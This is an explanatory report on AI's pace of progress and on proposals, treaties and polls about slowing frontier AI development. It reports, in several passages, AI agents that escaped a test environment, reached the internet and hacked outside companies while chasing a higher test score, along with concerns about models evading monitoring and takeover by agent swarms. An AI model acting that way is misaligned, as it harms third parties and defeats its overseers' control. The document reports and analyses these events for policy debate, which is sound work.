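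Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science* (September 2026). Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week, enough time for about 20 percent more work in a 40-hour week. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while only 25 percent said it had shrunk. Ideas were arriving faster than people could test them, so the bottleneck had moved to experiments and checking. Checking also lagged in October, when OpenAI published a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

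Science can keep speeding up while the backlog of untested ideas grows, if scientists test more hypotheses than before but come up with even more new ones. The formula for research speed still applies, though, because a biologist who gets an idea in a minute instead of a week still has to wait for the cells to grow.

AI companies are the main exception to the slow adoption seen in most workplaces. Their work is mostly software, they control their own computers, and they have strong reasons to reorganise around AI. The Rundown AI reports that agents at OpenAI now run for a combined 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. Running time does not measure output, but this level of use means that slow adoption elsewhere may not restrain the feedback that makes AI more capable.

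### One user or millions

Some of the harms people expect from AI can happen only if it is widely used. For example, AI cannot put most translators out of work until most of their customers use it. For these harms, the argument from diffusion is strong, and national laws will usually be enough.

A cyberattack or an engineered pathogen needs only one capable user, so how many people have access to AI matters more than how many have adopted it in their work. Access also spreads far faster than changes in the way people work. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with the company's Muse agent in six weeks, CNA reported. If one person in a million would use such a system to cause serious harm, at least ten of those users would do so. Meta can close their accounts, but it could not cut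 off their access if they had downloaded the model.

AI can cause damage without a malicious user. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that its own AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI stopped the damage, but the incident happened inside the company during development, before the product had reached any users.

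The argument that AI spreads slowly still partly applies to the worst cases. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly distinguish between what a system can do and the power its user has in the world. Somebody who wants to release a pathogen needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill as well as a capable model, and faces some of the same delays as an honest biologist. These requirements make a catastrophe less likely, but how much less depends on the weapon, since a cyberattack may require little beyond a computer.

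Slow diffusion can also make people less safe, because defences have to spread too. The PHP fixes had to reach every website that used the vulnerable versions. Large organisations like the BBC can react within hours, but a small clinic may have nobody assigned to watch for fixes. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. A government could begin building it domestically by paying for automatic updates and for technicians to help those who are slow to install them.

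## Proposals and negotiations to slow AI, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, more and more people have asked governments to slow AI development, and in 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies joined them. They argue that AI improves exponentially, laws take years, and no company or country can safely slow down alone, which is close to the general argument for global regulation. Companies have since made some voluntary promises, and the United States and China have agreed to warn each other about serious incidents, but no international agreement limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

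### From a pause to preparation

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major laboratory paused. One signatory, Elon Musk, had set up his own AI company earlier that month.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. He argued that the models of that year could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so using them to learn how to control later models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

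In October 2025 the same institute organised a much shorter statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost all mental work, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The ban has no fixed end date, so it could be permanent.

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published in July 2026, came from employees of AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives also signed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI, which means deliberately limiting how fast companies develop the most capable systems. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter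 Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

The request is modest and required nothing of the signatories' employers. It is still useful, because governments have usually acted quickly only where an official already had the power to act. If inspectors need three years to learn how to check a data centre, a government that starts training them in an emergency will have no qualified inspectors for three years.

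On 21 July, a week before the letter appeared, OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading advocate of faster progress, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training. He added that developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

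### Amodei's three essays

Amodei made the case in three essays between June and November 2026, asking for more each time. The June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared politicians to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei thought AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in that time.

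Amodei used the Collingridge dilemma to explain why he had not asked for strict rules sooner. In 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have required useless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers more open about safety. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were definite enough for binding rules modelled on those for aviation. Under these rules, outside experts would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed.

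Amodei wrote that AI might soon look less like an aeroplane and more like material for a nuclear weapon, which could call for tougher measures, but he did not want to get ahead of the evidence. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint that policy was already at least a year behind. If a legislature needs several years to act, it has to start on the tougher measures before the evidence for them is complete.

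Three months later Amodei had moved on to arguing that development itself should slow, for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. And in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had broken into systems nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet, potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Even if the danger took twice as long to arrive as he feared, it would come within two years, much sooner than a law that took as long as the EU's AI Act.

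The September plan has three steps:

1. Every leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as bank supervisors sometimes do in banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

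Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators have started work and that a White House accord recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry.

The November essay turns the plan into an outline for American legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and admit evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. (His company had sounded more open to one in June, when two of its executives proposed a coordinated slowdown or temporary pause, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reported.)

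The wait corrects a weakness in the June plan, which did nothing about a company's own use of a model before its release. It is also short enough for a company to survive. Chinese developers have recently matched leading released models after four to seven months, so if American companies lost the full length of each wait, they would lose their lead between the second wait and the fourth. The actual loss would be smaller because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

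It is much less clear whether 60 to 90 days is long enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Companies would need at least four full 90-day waits to gain one year, and there may not be four more generations of models before the danger he describes.

### A limit on what models can do

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the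 first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

They did suggest a yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed a week earlier that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. (Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.) During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each next fragment. If it gives the N fragments that actually come next in a test passage the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then its loss is the average surprise:

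**loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N**

Perplexity is e^loss. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice between seven equally likely fragments. Lower perplexity is better, and it has fallen steadily as models have improved. Unlike most tests, the measure has no maximum score.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The main one is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and developers reward good results. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples.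 OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but a much lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by adjusting training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly argues that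 AI's share of the work on new models, and people's ability to monitor it, deserve at least as much attention as the usual scores.

Kaplan works for OpenAI's closest competitor, and outsiders cannot easily check his comparison because it combines Anthropic's internal scores with OpenAI's internal loss figures. Even if he is right, a limit on loss would still have some use. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* covers reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same were true of the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would cut progress from 14 points a year to about 7, roughly the pace before reasoning models arrived. Ivanov warns that the result may not transfer. Companies under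 a cap would put all their effort into the methods it still allowed, so the real reduction would probably be smaller.

### A treaty enforced through chips

The plans above all assume that development continues. One detailed draft treaty would instead have a coalition led by the United States and China halt it by banning large training runs and dangerous research until superintelligence could be developed safely. People could keep using today's safe AI systems.

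Because the parties would not trust one another, they would verify compliance by monitoring computing power. Training a leading model takes a vast number of arithmetic operations, which only large numbers of specialised chips can perform in a reasonable time. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4, and requires runs above 10²² to be monitored. This limit counts reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so Kaplan's main objection to perplexity does not apply.

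Inspectors would start at the factories, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced AI chips. They would track the chips from there and make owners keep every cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, at a declared site. To check what the chips were doing, inspectors could, for example, have the developer save copies of a model throughout its training, then repeat a randomly chosen stretch of the training on their own machines. A different result would mean the developer's records were false or incomplete.

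The threshold of 16 chips is sensible because one small hidden cluster is not much of a threat. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might manage 40 percent of that in practice, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Larger evasions are more dangerous. Twenty such clusters working together over the internet could reach that total in about three months, if slow connections did not hold them back too much. If the world had ten million H100s and inspectors found 99 percent of them, the missing 100,000 could reach it in about seven hours. Whoever had them would need to hide a building that used as much electricity as a small city, or scatter the chips and accept slower training.

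Better methods are a harder problem, because they reduce the computing power needed for the same result. If the requirement fell to a third every year, then after about two years a run of 10²³ operations would produce what had taken 10²⁴. The draft therefore also bans research into such improvements. But a few people with a modest number of chips can do this research, and they are much harder to find than a data centre. Inspectors would have to interview scientists and read their work, which would bring the treaty closer to the intrusive surveillance that critics of Bostrom's proposals feared. The ban would also be much harder to enforce in countries where AI laboratories do secret military work.

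The draft's advocates accept that advances in AI could make it less effective and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. Timing is also a problem, as it was for the Baruch Plan. China has reason to refuse a freeze today because it would preserve the American lead, but it would be very hard to persuade the US government to accept a freeze that let China catch up first.

### What governments have agreed

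Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. Their governments would create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold talks on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). They also planned a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. The White House calls the AI talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

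The next round was planned for Shenzhen, alongside an Asia-Pacific summit on 18 and 19 November. The Straits Times previewed it in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), drawing on a speech by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A fuller version, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The plans included no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

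EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that, shortly before the meeting, public statements still did not say who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. These details matter because a government whose AI has caused an accident has good reasons to keep quiet, especially if the accident would reveal a secret project.

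In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had already affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was a political statement with no way to verify compliance, though neither side gave up much, since no government has an obvious reason to let AI start a nuclear war.

In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments to discuss it. Neither can make rules, and both cover only non-military AI. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. Bodies like these can help bring about a treaty, but slowly. Governments set up the UN's climate panel in 1988, and the first binding limits on greenhouse gases, in the Kyoto Protocol, took effect in 2005.

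| Measure | What it does | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US-China incident channel | Lets each government warn the other | Political promise |
| US-China dialogue | Exchanges testing methods and discusses risks | Talks |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Keeps nuclear decisions with people | Political promise |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Summarise evidence and discuss it | Talks |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | Protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law where AI is used | Binding on states that ratify it, with an exemption for national security |
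| EU AI Act | Sets duties for makers and users of AI | Binding on anyone selling in the EU |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Require openness about safety | Binding on the companies they cover |

None of the binding measures in the table limits the pace of development or covers armies, so they fall far short of global regulation. The incident channel is closer to the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which made accidents less dangerous but removed no missiles.

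National governments can act faster on their own than by negotiating a treaty. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the US government acted twice within about five weeks in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to leading models. A treaty could build on such powers, since it would need governments that can make their own companies comply.

### Regulatory capture

The industry's role makes many people suspicious. Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that are supposed to control them, usually to keep smaller competitors out. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups have their own reasons to dislike rules that only large companies can easily afford.

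The political scientist Dave Karpf makes a similar objection, although he wants stronger regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is ahead of its competitors, is preparing to go public, and has told investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. A rule that slowed every company equally would keep Anthropic in the lead. Amodei himself says that one advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers would not lose their commercial position.

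Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published very similar proposals within five weeks of one another. Rules that the three strongest competitors in an industry all ask for deserve close scrutiny, though the three may have seen the same danger.

These interests are a reason to examine each measure separately, because regulatory capture is much more plausible for some than for others. Evaluators who report incidents could embarrass Anthropic, and a government able to block unsafe models could block Anthropic's. Those measures would be sensible whoever proposed them. Export controls on chips, which Amodei also wants, hurt only foreign developers, so his support for them is less informative. Testing costs would burden small companies most, but a threshold based on computing power exempts most of them.

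Critics also ask why companies want governments to impose limits they could adopt themselves. The usual answer is that a company that slowed down alone would lose to less careful rivals, the incentive that racing models describe. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) found executives and researchers who felt trapped by this. Pachocki wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also be violating American antitrust law, and Amodei says some kinds of coordination would need government support for this reason.

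That answer is only partly convincing. OpenAI paused its most capable models in September 2026 and says this came "at a real competitive cost", but it survived and released a leading model in November. Companies can clearly withstand some restraint, such as admitting evaluators or waiting a few weeks before using a new model for research. They probably could not withstand pausing for a year while their competitors continued. Long delays therefore require regulation, and a company's willingness to accept short ones is a fair test of whether it is sincere in what it says about long ones.

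### Competition with China

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would not do the same. Trump agreed to the incident channel in September but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) describe mistrust, competition and American accusations of AI theft as obstacles to working together, though the experts they consulted saw some room to cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity.

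If China ignored an American slowdown, the United States could safely slow down only for as long as its lead lasted. For released models, that lead is now four to seven months. It would be longer if American companies' unreleased models were counted, and shorter if Chinese developers are also holding models back. A lead of this size is long enough for Amodei's waiting periods but not for a year's pause.

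Amodei proposes lengthening the lead over China by denying it advanced chips while negotiating with it over safety. He would form a coalition of democracies that share chips among themselves and make membership steadily more attractive, until perhaps the whole world joins. Meanwhile, the longer lead would give American companies more time to be careful.

The two halves of this plan conflict. Chinese leaders have less reason to accept inspectors from a country that is trying to hold back their industry. Export controls also encourage smuggling and Chinese chip production, and no international register would list the chips from either source. But controls might make China more willing to negotiate, because a country that expects to lose a race has more to gain from an agreement to stop racing. Nobody knows which effect is stronger.

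The objection about China is a strong argument against a long American slowdown but a weak one against negotiation. Nobody has proposed an agreement that would bind only the United States, which would be foolish. The draft treaty centres on verification because neither side would trust the other. The Soviet Union was a more hostile rival than China is now, and it still signed arms agreements with the United States. By then, however, both countries had large arsenals, and it was too late to prevent the weapons.

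### Critics who want a ban

People who want superintelligence banned think pacing its development concedes too much, because they doubt that a machine nobody knows how to control is worth building. In their view, Altman and Brockman's rising limits would give companies official permission for each step towards the danger. Some of these critics have less to gain than the executives. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

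Amodei replies that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and that it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But Anthropic would be making that judgment itself, with an enormous amount of money depending on the answer. This is a good reason for somebody else to decide, whichever side is right about the technology.

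The two sides disagree most about what the extra time would achieve. If a year or two of research on current models can make their successors reliably safe, pacing has most of the benefit of a ban with much smaller drawbacks. If the research fails, pacing only postpones the disaster, unless the limits hold until somebody can show that raising them is safe. A pacing agreement with that condition would work as a ban until the safety problem was solved. Altman and Brockman's proposal could become such an agreement, but only if an independent body, not the companies, decided when the condition had been met.

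## What experts and the public expect and want

Governments are unlikely to slow AI for long without public support, or to start on a treaty that their advisers think is hopeless. Recent surveys find that most Americans want AI slowed and that many experts expect it to outrun regulators. Support for international rules is weakest in the United States and China, whose agreement matters most. Surveys cannot settle whether global regulation is justified, but they help show how realistic it is.

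### European policy experts

In a Delphi survey, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds, usually seeing the group's earlier answers so that their views can converge. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) studied the future of European AI governance using a Policy Delphi, a variant meant to bring out disagreements. In April 2024 they invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, companies and EU institutions. Twenty-nine took part, 22 of them in the first round and 19 in the second.

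Eighteen of the 22 thought AI would likely develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving gaps in regulation. The other four were neutral. Eighteen of the 21 who answered the next question wanted robust global governance through treaties or international bodies by the end of the decade, but only six of 22 thought it likely.

The statement about gaps is easy to agree with, since even a small gap would make it true. One respondent still objected that the idea of law lagging behind innovation is old and "not universally true". This person argued that the AI Act and the EU's privacy law are not tied to particular technologies and are meant to set out values that new technologies must meet. That describes the Biological Weapons Convention well, but it fits the AI Act less well, because legislators had to add the chapter on general-purpose models late.

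The panel gave more weight to enforcing the AI Act than to how it is drafted. In the second round, two thirds of respondents called resources for the enforcing authorities very important to keeping the Act up to date, while only a third said the same of a technology-neutral definition of AI.

Support for global governance did not always extend to strict limits. Only 10 of 21 respondents thought it desirable to severely restrict larger and more capable models for safety reasons. Many respondents apparently wanted milder international rules.

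With so few respondents, one person's answer moves a result by almost five percentage points. Only two people from industry answered in the first round and one in the second, which probably made the panel friendlier to regulation. The answers also predate the AI Act's entry into force and the first reasoning models.

According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development at the 2026 World Economic Forum, but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. Such pessimism can be partly self-fulfilling, because officials who consider a treaty hopeless will not spend years preparing one.

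### AI researchers

In 2023, AI researchers were divided over how fast the field should move. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues and asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose slower progress than the current rate, 38 percent chose faster progress, and 27 percent chose the current rate.

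A larger survey by University College London reached 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 percent saw more benefits than risks in AI, while 9 percent saw the reverse. When asked what one thing worried them most, 3 percent named existential risks.

Opinion seems to have shifted since then. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That goes further than the letter AI company employees signed in July, in which they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

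The two results are not directly comparable, because Grace and colleagues asked about AI progress in general, while the new survey asked about the frontier, where only a few companies work. A university researcher can favour slowing those companies without giving up their own work. Still, a rise from about a third to more than half is large, and it came after AI agents had attacked outside companies and begun to speed up AI research.

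A treaty would also depend on what Chinese experts think, and there is little evidence on how their views compare with those of American experts. In July 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommended surveying AI experts in China and the United States about the risks and the best ways to reduce them. It predicted that the answers would conflict, with no clear majority, which would make it hard for negotiators to agree on when a pause could end.

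### Americans on the pace of AI

The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27 percent thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

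Two earlier surveys allow a comparison: Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey, whose 2023 results appear in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*.

| Survey | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
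| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | Not reported |

Pew let people say they were not sure, and fewer chose "about right" or "too slowly" than in the AP-NORC poll. The share who said "too fast" was almost the same, so that answer does not seem to depend much on which options people are given. Pew asked in February, months before OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, so the answer was not just a reaction to the summer's news.

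The parties may be moving apart, however. In YouGov (2026), a poll from late May, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. By September, AP-NORC put those figures at 76 and 54 percent. Results from two pollsters can differ for many reasons, but YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows a similar split in a single series. Between 2023 and 2026, the share concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals and stayed near 45 percent among conservatives. This matters for a treaty because ratification takes two thirds of the US Senate, and neither party is likely to hold that many seats alone.

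### How wording changes the answer

Poll results on AI's threat to human survival vary with the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73 percent of Americans concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, with 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll from the same month in which about two thirds saw at least a moderate risk. Neither figure estimates how likely extinction is, since someone who puts the chance at 1 percent could reasonably be very concerned.

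Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing so by themselves. Fifty-two percent chose human misuse and 33 percent chose AI agents. Rules that dealt only with loss of control would therefore not address the threat that worries most Americans more.

Support for a halt depends heavily on which alternatives a poll offers. In 2025, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* found 67 percent in favour of pausing work on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place. Verasight told respondents that some experts had proposed this and offered no milder option. Common Dreams reported in September 2026 that more than two thirds of voters agreed with a proposal in Congress to pause AI development until there are guardrails and to ban superintelligence. But when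 Quinnipiac offered four options that month, only 30 percent wanted companies to stop until the safety of powerful systems could be evaluated, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

In the Quinnipiac poll, a combined 77 percent wanted companies to slow down or stop, while 64 percent told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Polls in 2023 also differed, with 49 percent calling the pace too fast in one and 72 percent preferring a slowdown in another. Evidently some people have no strong view about the current speed but agree to caution when a pollster suggests it. The size of the majority is therefore uncertain by ten points or more, although a majority appears under nearly every wording.

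### Opinion in other countries

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, finds that excitement and nervousness about AI are now almost equally common worldwide, and that the same people often feel both. Excitement is more common in Asia and Latin America, and nervousness is more common in Europe and North America. Attitudes have changed little since a sudden shift between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, although AI has changed enormously.

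The regional pattern roughly fits Jones's model, in which people with lower incomes have more to gain from growth and so accept more risk. Trust in government may also explain some of it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate it. Online surveys in poorer countries also tend to reach people who are richer and more urban than average, so they could overstate enthusiasm there.

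Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that across 25 countries, a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. People in most other countries might therefore distrust a treaty written only by the United States and China, the two leading AI powers.

### Support for international rules

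The best evidence on public views of international AI rules comes from an experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they showed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States pairs of imaginary plans for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. The plans varied randomly in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. These features varied independently, so the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices. Having to choose between plans also makes it harder for people to agree with everything than in an ordinary poll.

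Safety mattered most to people, who chose plans that put it first 12 percentage points more often than plans that favoured innovation. They preferred international to national rules by only about 3 points, equivalent to a vote of about 51.5 to 48.5 percent on that feature alone. This preference was stronger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing, which makes sense because a country's own laws cannot protect it from a foreign army.

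People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. Americans showed no clear preference, and the 2,036 Chinese respondents preferred national ones. The Chinese respondents also leaned slightly towards safety over innovation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Yet support for regulating AI in general was highest in China, Britain and the United States. People in China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, therefore want rules but are less interested in sharing control of them with other countries.

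This does not rule out an agreement. Lundgren and Tallberg found that even the less popular features scored above the midpoint of the scale, so people who prefer national rules do not necessarily oppose a treaty. The Chinese government also does not have to win elections. But the plans did not cover inspectors, secret laboratories or what would happen if a rival cheated, and those details would probably decide how much political support a real treaty received.

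American polls that mention other countries rarely describe an international agreement. In 2024, TIME reported a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI. Fifty percent of voters wanted the United States to use its lead in AI to prevent any country from building powerful AI, by enforcing safety restrictions and tests, while 23 percent wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The first option is closer to control by one superpower than to a treaty.

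Another campaigning group, the Future of Life Institute (2025), asked Americans who should decide how advanced AI develops. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientists were among the top choices, and AI companies came fourth. But when Fox News asked in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28 percent of voters chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress. In Quinnipiac's poll the following September, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People seem to agree much more that somebody should regulate AI than on who should do it.

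### Accepting the costs

In several polls, large majorities favored safety even if it meant slower AI development. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. Gallup found in 2025 that 80 percent wanted to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly, while 9 percent put speed first. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77 percent preferred slow, careful development, even if that delayed breakthroughs.

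These results are less impressive than they look because most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so to them "even if it slows AI down" describes a benefit. The questions measure willingness to accept a tradeoff only among the few people who would otherwise want AI to go faster.

Opinion also changes when the question mentions what people might lose. Ipsos (2026) reports that people in 21 countries, asked to weigh advances from AI against protecting the industries it affects, preferred the advances. Google paid for the survey. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans called it very or extremely important for their government to protect workers, but they did not have to choose between goals. About half gave the same rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China.

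A specific price can change opinion sharply. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 percent would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23 percent if the data centre added $5 a month to their energy bills, and to 12 percent if it added $50. Here the cost counted against AI, which helps those who want to slow it, but support for a slowdown might fall just as sharply if the slowdown raised prices or lowered the value of people's pensions.

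Many of the drawbacks of a slowdown would be harder to notice. Patients, for example, rarely know that a drug would have arrived two years earlier under different rules. Companies know exactly which products they had to delay, so they and their investors may resist a slowdown most strongly, even if most of the public continues to support it.
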